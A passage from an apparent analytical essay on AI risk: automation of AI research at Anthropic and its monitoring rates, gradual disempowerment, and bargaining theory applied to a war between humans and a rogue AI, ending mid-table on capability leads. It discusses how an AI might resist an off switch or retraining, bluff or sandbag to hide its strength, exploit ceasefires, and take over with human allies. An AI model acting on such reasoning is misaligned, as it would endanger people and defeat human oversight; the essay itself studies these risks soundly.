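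Research is also gradually being handed over to AI. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported for Reuters that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August and collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. IT之家's Chinese news story *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that at this level AI can do most of a task from general instructions while people only supervise. The share that Claude led had been below 1% in February. Anthropic based the figures on about 15,000 sampled tasks and relied on Claude's own judgment of how automated they were.

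METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also found a large effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

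The speed-up gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic would lose if it stopped using AI. Researchers need computing power as well as time, so making their work faster does not speed up overall progress by the same amount. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI may have to make researchers about ten times as productive to keep overall progress at double its old pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. If these estimates are roughly right, a company that gave up AI on its own would lose most of its research capacity while its competitors kept theirs.

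Use elsewhere is much lower. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 81% of 1,260 social scientists surveyed in February and March had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, which write and run code themselves. Academics are an imperfect guide to ordinary workplaces, but the gap shows that many people who have tried AI have not yet delegated whole tasks to it.

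None of these percentages measures control directly, since people can let AI write all their code and still decide what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 coding sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures of control, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised.

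The figures on supervision are more worrying than those on code. Soni reported that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that an automated monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of their decisions. A low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses problems. According to IT之家, another monitor checks transcripts after the fact, flags about 100,000 a week, and passes about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, to people for review.

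One employee told Anthropic that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is only one remark, but it resembles the grid company's problem. Anthropic is probably at an early stage of that problem, because most of its engineers presumably learned to program before AI could do it for them and have had little time to forget.

### Could people keep control anyway?

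AI systems are property, so their owners could in principle replace them, voters could tax or restrict them, and courts could enforce the rules. Governments might also give every citizen a share in AI companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites a reply by Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of them stayed rich for generations, so the precedent is not frightening in itself. The larger problem is that property rights depend on police, officials and judges, and AI may be doing much of their work too. Legal protections would help most if governments adopted them while they still needed their citizens.

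Handing decisions to AI could also benefit people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an AI that truly served them could increase their effective control. Someone who can't afford a lawyer or follow a planning dispute might gain a lot from a loyal AI representative. Kulveit and his co-authors include such AI delegates among their own possible remedies.

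*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that giving individuals AI representatives would help a little. But states and corporations pursue their own goals, and they would have AI too. If everyone's abilities increased together, individuals might have no more influence than before, and a large company could afford more and faster AI than any of its customers. Honest representatives could at least warn people where a policy was leading, which is a serious objection to the idea that humanity would lose control without noticing. However, a country that understood the danger might still carry on because it expected its rivals to.

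People might also deal with the problems as they appear. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises this possibility and guesses that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, is far more pessimistic. In 2024 he put an additional 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. Both estimates are personal judgments, and they differ so widely because there is little evidence to base them on.

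Competition is the main reason to doubt that people would respond in time. Christiano expects that some states might slow down sharply and then fall behind economically and militarily. Restrictions cost money, and the more they cost, the more companies gain by evading them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts that people will keep granting AI more power voluntarily, even if each system does what its user and developer want. There might be no single moment at which anyone could refuse. Managers of the power grid, for example, would cancel a training course one year and leave some posts unfilled the next, and nobody would ever vote on whether to hand the grid over to AI.

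Rules that apply to every company would make refusal easier. A law requiring yearly practice at running the grid by hand would raise all competitors' costs, so none would lose business by obeying it. In the fourth year after the handover, the company in the example would still have plenty of people to carry out such a law, but by the twelfth year it would need the AI's help to do so.

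## Why the two sides would fight, and why fighting would go on

People who see that they are losing control may refuse to hand over anything more, and an AI may refuse to give back what it already runs. These refusals alone are not enough to cause a war, because fighting would destroy power stations, data centres and cities that both sides may want. Both could do better by agreeing at the start on roughly the division that a war would have produced. Political scientists have long asked why governments sometimes fail to do this. Their answers also help explain how long wars last, because whatever prevents a deal before the fighting can keep preventing one after it starts.

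### The deal that both sides should prefer

The standard version of the argument comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two players can divide $100 in any way they agree on. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average ($50 minus $20). Neither should accept less than that, but both should prefer any split that gives each of them more, such as $50 each or even $65 and $35.

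The same reasoning applies to a dispute between people and AI. Let everything at stake be worth 1, and let *p* be the AI's chance of winning a war and taking all of it. If the war costs the two sides *c*(AI) and *c*(human), it is worth *p* − *c*(AI) to the AI and 1 − *p* − *c*(human) to people. Both sides then prefer a deal to a war whenever the AI's share, *x*, satisfies

*p* − *c*(AI) < *x* < *p* + *c*(human).

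Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of winning, and war would do 0.1 of damage to it and 0.2 to people. War is then worth 0.2 to the AI and 0.5 to people, so both do better under any deal that gives the AI a share between 0.2 and 0.5. If the AI gets 0.35, for example, each side gains 0.15 compared with fighting. The range of possible deals is 0.3 wide, which equals the total damage the war would have done.

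Fearon measures what each side would lose by fighting against what it hopes to win. An AI that wants the resources of the whole solar system might consider the loss of half its data centres minor, which would narrow the range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting.

The result depends on three assumptions. Both sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Neither side can prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a guaranteed share worth the same on average. And they must be able to divide whatever they are fighting over. Fearon thinks the last assumption usually holds, since governments can add money or concessions on other issues to even out a bargain.

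Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that a war over something indivisible is a lottery in which both sides also suffer the losses of fighting. They could instead draw lots with the same odds and avoid those losses. This applies to an off switch, which seems indivisible because people either can turn the AI off or can't. But the draw would settle the dispute only if an AI that lost then let people install the switch.

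Two main explanations remain for wars between rational opponents. They may misjudge each other's strength and have reasons to lie about their own, or they may find a deal they both like but be unable to trust each other to keep it, which is called a *commitment problem*. Fearon doesn't deny that leaders also start wars out of anger, vanity or stupidity, but he wants to explain why wars could happen even if they didn't.

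### Misjudging an unfamiliar opponent

If both players in the $100 game are certain they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, so no split can satisfy both. Less extreme optimism has the same effect. In the AI example, if people still put the AI's chance of winning at 30% but the AI puts it at 70%, the AI will accept no less than 0.6 and people will offer no more than 0.5.

The two sides could try to settle the matter by talking, but each side does better in a negotiation if the other thinks it is strong. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Russia refused serious concessions because it thought Japan was too weak to attack. The Japanese government knew more about its own reformed army and had much better intelligence about Russian forces. As Fearon explains, Japan could not simply announce this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how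 Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

A powerful AI would have the same trouble. It could prove that it can shut down a national power grid by shutting one down for an hour, but engineers would then look for the weakness it had used.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI in detail and argues that the usual ways of judging an enemy would work badly. Scores on AI tests can't be turned into odds of winning a war. Governments can count an opponent's tanks and study its earlier campaigns, but humans and AI have never fought a war. Germs and poison gas wouldn't harm a server, and the AI would make decisions far faster than any general. Its developers can't reliably read its plans from its internal workings, and it may behave differently in a war than it did in their tests.

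All this makes the outcome hard to predict, but two sides that are equally unsure can still agree that the odds are even and make a deal. Goldstein therefore gives reasons to expect them to disagree about the odds. People and AI may analyse the same evidence in different ways, and bluffing works better when there are few facts to check it against. He also expects many people to be overconfident because they think of AI as a tool. Someone who believes that a machine can only obey will put the chance of human victory at 100% and see no point in negotiating.

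The last reason seems most convincing, though it may weaken as AI agents become more visibly independent. The claim that people and AI would interpret the evidence differently is harder to assess. AI systems learn largely from human writing, so they might judge a war much as a well-read human strategist would.

### Why a growing AI can't make a believable promise

Even two sides that agree about the odds can go to war if those odds are about to change. Suppose again that the AI has a 30% chance of winning today, but everyone knows this will rise to 80% in the next period and stay there. The AI could then get 0.7 in each period by fighting (0.8 minus 0.1 in war losses). It will never accept less, so people can then expect at most 0.3 in each period.

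If people fight now, they can expect 0.5 in every period. This assumes that the winner keeps everything for good and that the damage lowers the value of every later period too. If the AI instead makes its most generous possible offer, letting people have everything today, they get 1 in the first period and at most 0.3 in each period after that.

The choice depends on how patient people are, which a discount factor, γ, measures as it did for the AI in the shutdown model. Fighting is worth 0.5 / (1 − γ) in total, and peace is worth at most 1 + 0.3γ / (1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that fighting is better when 0.5 is greater than 1 − 0.7γ, or when γ is above 5/7 (about 0.71).

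| Discount factor (γ) | Value to people of fighting now | Value to people of the best peaceful offer |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| 0.8 | 2.50 | 2.20 |
| 0.9 | 5.00 | 3.70 |

A factor of 0.71 does not require much patience. If each period is a year, a government would pass the threshold as long as it cared about next year at least three-quarters as much as this one. The calculation also favors peace by letting people make the offers after the AI has grown stronger. In Fearon's version, the rising side makes all the demands. If the AI did so here, people would get nothing in later periods, because a war they would probably lose would be worth 0 to them (1 − 0.8 − 0.2). The threshold would then fall to 0.5. Fearon also counts the cost of war only once, so his formula gives different numbers.

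Peace fails in the example because the shift in power is large compared with the harm done by war. The AI's chance of winning rises by 0.5, while a war reduces the two sides' combined payoff by 0.3. If the AI's chance rose only to 50%, people could still hope for 0.6 in each later period, which is better than fighting. Powell derives a more general condition of this kind and concludes that large, rapid shifts in power make bargaining break down. A slower shift gives the rising side more time to compensate the other.

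People in this example attack because, as Fearon puts it, the weakening side fears the peace it will have to accept, not because they expect the AI to attack them later. The AI could sincerely want to avoid a war and still be unable to promise that it would ask for no more than 0.35 once it could get 0.7.

Goldstein thinks AI makes this problem worse. Developers have found that more data and computing power make models predictably better, so everyone can see that AI will get stronger. Some abilities also appear suddenly, and AI that improves AI could speed everything up. He considers sudden jumps particularly dangerous, because two rational sides may be able to keep adjusting their deal if power shifts smoothly.

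This theory also implies that the AI would want to wait, because a side that is growing stronger wants peace for now. The side that is falling behind should be the one to start a war. But *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) cites Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that went to war, which the standard models of Fearon and Powell don't predict. An AI might also attack first if it expects people to attack before it grows much stronger.

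An AI would have its own reasons to distrust people. Suppose it agreed to let its developer keep an off switch in return for a guarantee that nobody would delete it. Once the switch worked, the developer could break the guarantee with few consequences. Researchers might also learn to retrain the AI so that it no longer wanted what it had bargained for. An AI that expects to lose its advantage is in the same position as the humans in the table.

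The advantage of a surprise attack makes a peaceful deal harder to reach. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of winning if it strikes first but only a 10% chance if people do. A deal would have to give the AI at least 0.4 to keep it from attacking suddenly, but people would do better by attacking than by giving up more than 0.3. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a shoot-out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

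The rising side could in principle agree to stop rising. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, to remove the reason for a preventive war. An AI could likewise accept a limit on its computing power, and Goldstein recommends caps on how fast AI capabilities grow. But he recognizes that such agreements themselves shift power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in the next negotiation, as do people if they let the AI improve itself a little. Finland faced this problem in 1939, when Stalin demanded some small islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the advantage to demand more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

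### What fighting can and can't settle

Most wars between countries are short. Powell cites Bennett and Stam's figures for 78 interstate wars between 1816 and 1985, which lasted about 15 months on average. Thirteen lasted at least three years, and only six of those lasted at least five. These long wars raise the average a lot, and the other 65 averaged at most about nine months. Civil wars tend to last much longer.

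Many wars end early partly because fighting corrects misjudgments. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models two sides that fight a series of battles and make offers in between. Each battle moves the front one step towards one side's complete defeat. One side does not know how likely its opponent is to win a battle, but it learns from the results and from the offers the opponent makes or refuses. If both sides know the odds from the start, they settle without fighting. Otherwise, they may fight until they have learned enough to agree, which can happen long before either is beaten.

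A few battles could be enough to show people how strong an AI is. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be weak, with a 30% chance of winning each battle, or strong, with a 70% chance. If it wins four of the first five, they should be about 93% sure that it is strong. To settle, they need only believe that the AI's demands are reasonable given its strength, not that they will lose the war.

In a correction with the same main title, *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, Slantchev (2006) found a mistake in the original proof that the delay can last just long enough to reveal the hidden information. The exact timing in the model therefore deserves less confidence than the general idea.

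Learning can also be slow. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, find that wars can last a long time when the hidden information is about military strength. In their model, the chance that a continuing war ends in a deal first falls and then rises as the war goes on.

The two sides might keep fighting partly because accepting an offer can reveal weakness. In Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, a government fights rebels whose strength it doesn't know. Weak rebels would like to accept a modest offer, but the government could then see that they were weak and offer less. So the government makes offers that nobody would accept, and fights. If the rebels survive for long enough, it makes an offer that even strong rebels will take. Similarly, a rogue AI that gladly accepted one guarded data centre in exchange for peace would reveal a lot about how badly the war was going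 for it.

An AI that changes during the war would be even harder to learn about. Four victories in March would be poor evidence of its strength in September if it had since designed a better version of itself or lost half its chips. It could also lose a few battles on purpose to hide its strength. Armies also change during wars between countries, but rarely so much within months.

Commitment problems are different, because a battle doesn't make a promise any easier to believe. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) uses nine case studies and statistics on two centuries of interstate wars to argue that this is why a few wars become so long and destructive. Leaders who expected an easy victory soon discover their mistake. Leaders who misled their public about the reasons for a war find it harder to keep doing so as news arrives from the front. But a country fighting to prevent its own decline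 still faces that decline after a lost battle, so it tends to keep its ambitious aims even when the war goes badly. Weisiger counts the Persian Gulf War among the short wars caused by leaders' optimism, and the Second World War and the Iran–Iraq War among the wars driven by commitment problems.

Weisiger adds a second way for a war to become unlimited. A country that attacks out of fear says so, but its victim takes this for an excuse and concludes that the attacker is aggressive by nature. The victim sees no point in signing a treaty with such an enemy, so it demands unconditional surrender. Weisiger thinks this happens most easily when the victim never planned to do what the attacker feared.

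People could easily make this mistake about an AI. If an AI attacked because it expected to be deleted, many people would conclude that it had wanted to destroy them all along. They might be right, and nobody could check by looking at its weights. If a government instead attacked an AI that had no hostile plans, the AI might conclude that humans would never tolerate it, and then it too would have a reason to fight to the end.

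More knowledge doesn't always bring peace, either. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler in 1939 as it grew surer of what he wanted. If better tools for reading an AI's goals confirmed people's worst fears about it, they would clear up a misunderstanding but make compromise less likely.

Without a deal, a war over a commitment problem tends to continue until one side has disabled the other. That may happen quickly, so such wars are not always long.

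The conflict might also end without total victory if the fighting stops the shift in power. In the worked example, people attack because the AI's chance of winning is about to rise from 30% to 80%. If they destroyed the factories that supply its chips and its chance stayed at 30%, a share between 0.2 and 0.5 would again be better for both sides than fighting, and nobody would need to hunt down the last copy of the AI. The theory explains little about endings of this kind. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise the standard accounts of commitment problems because they explain why wars begin but don't properly explain how peace returns.

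### The case for compromise

Matthew Barnett, who also objects to the idea of a single AI staging a coup, thinks AIs would usually prefer to trade. An AI that wants more resources can try to seize them, or it can get them legally by working and investing. A war would use up resources and might fail. If people were weak, it would also bring little benefit, because they would pose no threat and have only a small share of the world's wealth to take. So a takeover may become less attractive to AIs as it becomes easier.

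Barnett also doubts that one AI would ever be strong enough. Wealth and power are very unequal among people, companies and countries, but one of them rarely holds more than 80% of the total. He expects many AIs with different aims to live under laws descended from today's, which would let people keep their property even after AIs became far more capable. In one outline of this argument, he put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within 50 years at perhaps 10%.

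Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein are less optimistic about what would happen without new laws. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they describe a situation in which people and a fairly powerful AI must each decide whether to attack without knowing what the other will do. They illustrate it with these payoffs.

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
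| **Humans hold back** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts. An AI could then sell its work, keep the money and sue customers who didn't pay. Neither side would have to trust the other with everything at once, and each successful trade would give both a reason to trade again. If trade made peace worth more than 5,000 to each side, neither would gain by attacking an opponent that held back. Both might still attack, though, because a side that expected an attack would do better by attacking too.

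Giving AIs rights would address one cause of conflict. The earlier formula for when an AI should attack suggests that an AI expecting deletion has little to lose, and that savings and legal protection would give it more to lose. But trade prevents conflict only while each side needs something the other sells, and people would have less to sell as machines took over their work.

Other critics accept that a deal is likely but doubt that it would be a good one for people. The AI would reject any deal that gave it less than it expected to get from a war, so people could get a share of at most 1 − *p* + *c*(AI), where *p* is the AI's chance of winning and *c*(AI) is what it would lose by fighting. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and would lose 0.1% of what is at stake by fighting, people could get at most 1.1%.

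Whether a 1.1% share is a disaster depends on what is being divided. One percent of an economy spread across the solar system could make everyone rich, but one percent of the Earth's land would not feed the people alive today. Farms now take up about a third of all land, and even at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, people would need over 4% of it. Timing also matters, because an AI that hopes to expand into space may want the Earth's materials most at the beginning, when people need them too.

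The AI may also have less to lose from war than Barnett assumes. If it expects to control the resources of many stars, a war that sets it back 50 years could be a small loss. This reply is strongest for an AI with enormous long-term ambitions, and weak for one that wants to complete a project this year or avoid being retrained, because that AI might get most of what it wants from a modest deal.

### Could a settlement last?

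If the AI keeps getting stronger, a deal that was fair in January could be worthless by June. Legal rights would also protect people less once AI did the work of courts and police, as in a gradual handover.

AIs would doubt human promises too. Suppose AIs legally acquired 95% of the world's capital within a few years but had no votes. Governments would be tempted to tax most of it away, and the AIs would know this. Giving them votes in proportion to their numbers or wealth would mean abandoning the rule of one person, one vote, which few democracies could do so quickly.

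Either side could also use talks to gain time. According to UCLA's account of his research, Min distinguishes sincere negotiations from insincere ones, in which a government talks to win political support or rebuild its forces. An AI that doubled its abilities every few months would gain a great deal from a six-month ceasefire, whatever it intended when it signed. People might gain too, if they used the time to build data centres that the AI couldn't reach.

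AI might eventually make promises easier to check. Two sides might inspect an AI's weights, though no government can inspect a foreign leader's mind. They might also store the weights under joint guard or build a new AI together to enforce their agreement. If both sides trusted the enforcer, even a side that was gaining power could make a binding commitment. For now, nobody can reliably predict what a model will do by examining its weights, and someone could sabotage the new AI during training. The two sides could also get into a deadly fight over who controls the enforcer. These methods look more promising for a peacetime treaty, with months for inspection, than for one that has to stop a war within days.

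People could also keep some way to punish the AI for breaking a deal, such as control over equipment it needs. They would then have some bargaining power left and wouldn't have to rely on the AI's gratitude. Control over the equipment would work only as long as the AI couldn't replace it.

### How a war with AI would differ from a war between states

The bargaining model treats each side as one decision-maker. But humanity has nearly 200 governments and several competing AI companies, and some of them might rather ally with the AI than with each other. If Barnett is right that AIs would have different aims, the AIs might also take different sides, and the conflict could look more like a civil war with shifting alliances than a war between two sides.

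Goldstein replies to a related objection, that AIs couldn't fight a war because they have no government. They might gradually form a government by organising strikes, pooling money and then protecting one another. Or they could fight without one, as guerrillas do, perhaps beginning in a country with weak institutions. He suggests that using many different kinds of AI would make it harder for them to act together.

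AIs can be copied, which is another problem for the model. An AI that loses 10,000 copies may only need more chips to replace them, whereas a country can't quickly replace 10,000 soldiers. Counting deleted copies would therefore be a poor way to measure how much the war was harming the AI. Copies with different information might also disagree about whether to accept an offer, and an agreement with one would bind the others only if they chose to follow it.

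AIs might also merge. If two rival AIs trained a single successor to pursue some of what each wanted, people who had made peace with one of them could suddenly face an opponent with the strength of both. Developers already combine models by averaging their weights, but reliably combining two agents' goals is very different, and Barnett doubts it would be easy.

Wars between states often stay limited because both sides recognise the same stopping places, such as a river, a border or the rule against using nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these *focal points*. They work best when each side has something similar to lose. Goldstein worries that an AI might have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs, and that its data centres might stand in the middle of human cities. In his simple game, limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and total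 war 0.1. A side that holds back alone gets 0, and its opponent gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

He proposes creating focal points in advance. Governments could give AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, or publish a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers the AI would lose if it attacked that city. The list would be easier to arrange, but it would deter only an AI that cared about those computers and couldn't quickly move elsewhere.

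All of this applies only to AIs roughly as powerful as people. Goldstein leaves out dramatically stronger systems because humans could do them almost no harm. The model also doesn't fit an AI that causes destruction without considering offers.

Even an AI that wanted to surrender might not be able to. When Japan surrendered in August 1945, the emperor announced it on the radio and most of his forces stopped fighting, though a few soldiers held out in the jungle for decades. A swarm of AI agents may have no leader with that authority. Some copies might be offline when the order to surrender came, and others might reasonably suspect that people had faked it.

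## How long a lead in capability lasts

If a war doesn't end in a settlement, how long it lasts depends partly on how far ahead the AI is and how long it stays ahead. A *lead* can mean a lead in time, in discoveries or in what each side's systems can do. *Diffusion*, the spread of a capability from the side that first has it to its rivals, reduces a lead.

People would probably have other AI systems to help them fight a rogue AI. The fighting could last for months or years if those systems were loyal and nearly as capable as the rogue, but it might be over in days if the best loyal systems were far behind.

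### How quickly rivals have caught up before

Countries have usually lost a monopoly on a new military technology within a few years, though the delay has ranged from months to decades.

| Technology | First country | Next country | Delay |
|---|---|---|---:|
| All-big-gun battleship in service | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | 3 years |
| Atomic bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
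| Two-stage hydrogen bomb test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Stealth aircraft in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years |

The delays depend on what counts as catching up. Soviet scientists tested a weaker thermonuclear design in August 1953, only nine months after the first American test. The United States already had a satellite programme when Sputnik went up, so its four-month delay in launching a satellite does not show how long it would take to copy one.

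The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains such differences by cost and organisation. According to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of his book of the same name, a country that wants to copy a military innovation needs the money to buy or build the technology and must be able to change how it recruits, trains and fights. Suicide bombing, one of Horowitz's cases, is cheap, but many older armed groups never adopted it because it didn't suit how they were organised.

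Armed forces may have the same trouble with AI. In *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, former US navy secretary Richard Danzig says that AI's effect on the military will depend mostly on how well the military absorbs it. A government could have an excellent, loyal AI and still lose because its commanders hadn't learned to use it.

Weapons have also become harder to copy. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares Germany's imitation of the British battleship *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany caught up within three to five years, even though it had little experience of building warships and its navy ignored early intelligence about the new design. China had far more money, foreign investment and stolen data, but its aircraft was still inferior after 20 years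 of work.

They think the main reason is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Much of the knowledge needed to make them work together is *tacit*, which means engineers learn it by experience and can't fully write it down. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that stolen designs may be out of date or leave out how to produce certain materials. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The United States spent ten years and over $90 million relearning how to make a material for its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had retired or left.

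Political scientists were the article's main critics. Horowitz was one of two who replied to it in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). The comparison is also out of date, because China has now built hundreds of its stealth fighters.

AI models are much easier to steal than fighter aircraft. A spy who copies an aircraft's plans still needs a factory and thousands of engineers, but a thief with a model's weights can run it the same day on suitable chips. Training the next model depends more on tacit knowledge than running a stolen one does, so a developer could lose its lead in existing models overnight and still be ahead in making new ones. But AI may supply some of the engineering experience that imitators used to lack. Gilli and Gilli doubted in 2019 that AI could replace human intuition in this work, though that doubt is less justified now.

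### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it neither conquered the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building its own. The United States had very few bombs, about 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. It had a few dozen modified propeller bombers to deliver them, which would have had to get past Soviet fighters to reach targets that American planners often couldn't locate. The Soviet army could also have responded by invading Western Europe.

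Politics held the United States back as well. The mathematician John von Neumann, among others, favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, but few American leaders were willing to start a war that would kill millions of people. They also did not know how little time they had, and some planners expected the nuclear monopoly to last 10 or 20 years. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control, on terms that the Soviet government refused.

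Some of these limits would not apply to a rogue AI. Building fifty bombs took years, but starting another copy of a model takes minutes if the chips are available. A rogue AI also might not care how many people it killed. Getting a better weapon into use could still be a problem, because the AI would need people or machines to build what it designed.

Alex Weisiger, who studies long wars, doubts that even a secure nuclear monopoly would bring victory in ordinary disputes. Nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons, and the United States had ample firepower in Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose its preferred governments. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025), he expects the first country with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to gain less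 than many people fear. Opponents adapt, as in Ukraine, where each side has answered the other's drones with jamming equipment and simple nets.

His argument about adaptation applies to a rogue AI as much as to a government, if people survive the first attack. The argument about Afghanistan and Iraq is less reassuring, because an AI that could do without human workers would not need the population's cooperation the way an occupying army does.

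### The Spanish conquests

People who expect a quick AI takeover sometimes cite the small Spanish forces that defeated the two largest empires in the Americas. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in one afternoon in November 1532. They entered the Inca capital, Cuzco, a year later.

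But the war in Peru continued after the Spanish captured the ruler and the capital. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet, rebelled in 1536 and besieged Cuzco for months. He then withdrew to the forested mountains of Vilcabamba, where an independent Inca state survived until 1572, almost 40 years after the Spanish had disabled the central government in a day.

Steel, horses and guns explain only part of Spain's success against the Aztecs and Incas. Cortés lost many men when the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan in 1520, and he might well have been defeated for good if the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, had not taken him in. When he returned, local allies outnumbered his Spanish troops many times over, and smallpox had killed much of the city's population, including the new emperor. In Peru, an epidemic, probably smallpox, may have killed the previous Inca ruler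 and so led to the civil war that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived. Some peoples under Inca rule then joined the Spanish.

Historians disagree about how much each cause mattered. The causes also worked together, so nobody can say how far Cortés would have got with better weapons alone. If a rogue AI followed the same course, a modest technological lead might be enough, provided it also had human allies and a divided opponent. It would still have to deal with holdouts, as the Spanish did with the Inca state at Vilcabamba.

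The Spanish lead also shrank during the fighting. Manco's men used captured Spanish weapons, and Manco learned to ride. The Incas had forty years to learn, but that was not long enough for them to make steel or breed enough horses to change the outcome.

### Could a lead of a few months be decisive?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to work out how long a lead one AI project would need to gain such an advantage. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster and spread across many competing projects. Many people thought this ruled out a decisive strategic advantage, reasoning that no single project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

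Kokotajlo replied that it wouldn't have to. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. His example was the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster. He considered leads of that length fairly common in technology.

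A simple model explains how the leader might stay ahead. Each project makes discoveries and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Every project can use all published discoveries and its own secrets, so the project with the most secrets has the most knowledge to use. If more knowledge speeds up discovery, that project's lead over the next one grows, even though the rest of the world makes more discoveries in total.

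Leaks, spies and sales would reduce the lead. But Kokotajlo did not expect leaks to become 10 to 100 times more frequent just because research became that much faster, since people and their institutions would still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four years longer to build its own bomb. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

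A few months later, he concluded that he had made a serious mistake in the argument by treating a lead in discoveries as a lead in time. A rival that is 90 ideas behind needs three years to reach the leader's present position if it gains 30 ideas a year, but only 0.3 years if it gains 300. Faster progress therefore shortens the lead in time even if no ideas leak.

The leader can add to its secrets and still lose most of its lead, measured in years. Suppose the leader starts 90 ideas ahead. Each year everyone gains 270 published ideas, the leader adds 30 secret ones and its rival adds 20. After five years the leader is 140 ideas ahead, but its rival gains 290 ideas a year and would need less than six months to cover that distance. The leader would have to be 870 ideas ahead to restore a three-year lead.

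The lead in time would stay constant if the two projects shared nothing and each progressed in proportion to what it already knew. Kokotajlo compares them to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart, which stay three seconds apart even as the distance between them grows. Published research shortens the lead in time because it speeds up both projects far more than it widens the gap in capability between them.

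### Does power follow time or ideas?

The correction leaves open whether a short lead could be decisive, because the lead a project needs may also shrink. Suppose that when progress ran at 30 ideas a year, a country needed to be 30 years ahead, or 900 ideas, to conquer the world. At ten times the speed, it would need to be only three years ahead to have the same 900-idea lead. A project with a 90-idea lead has a tenth of what it needs at either speed. In this simple version, faster progress neither helps nor hurts the leader.

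Faster progress helps a project if its secrets still take as long to leak as before. If each discovery stays secret for two years, the number of secrets the project holds at any time is twice its yearly output.

| New ideas per year worldwide | Secrets held by a project that makes 10% of them | Secrets held by a project that makes 30% of them |
|---:|---:|---:|
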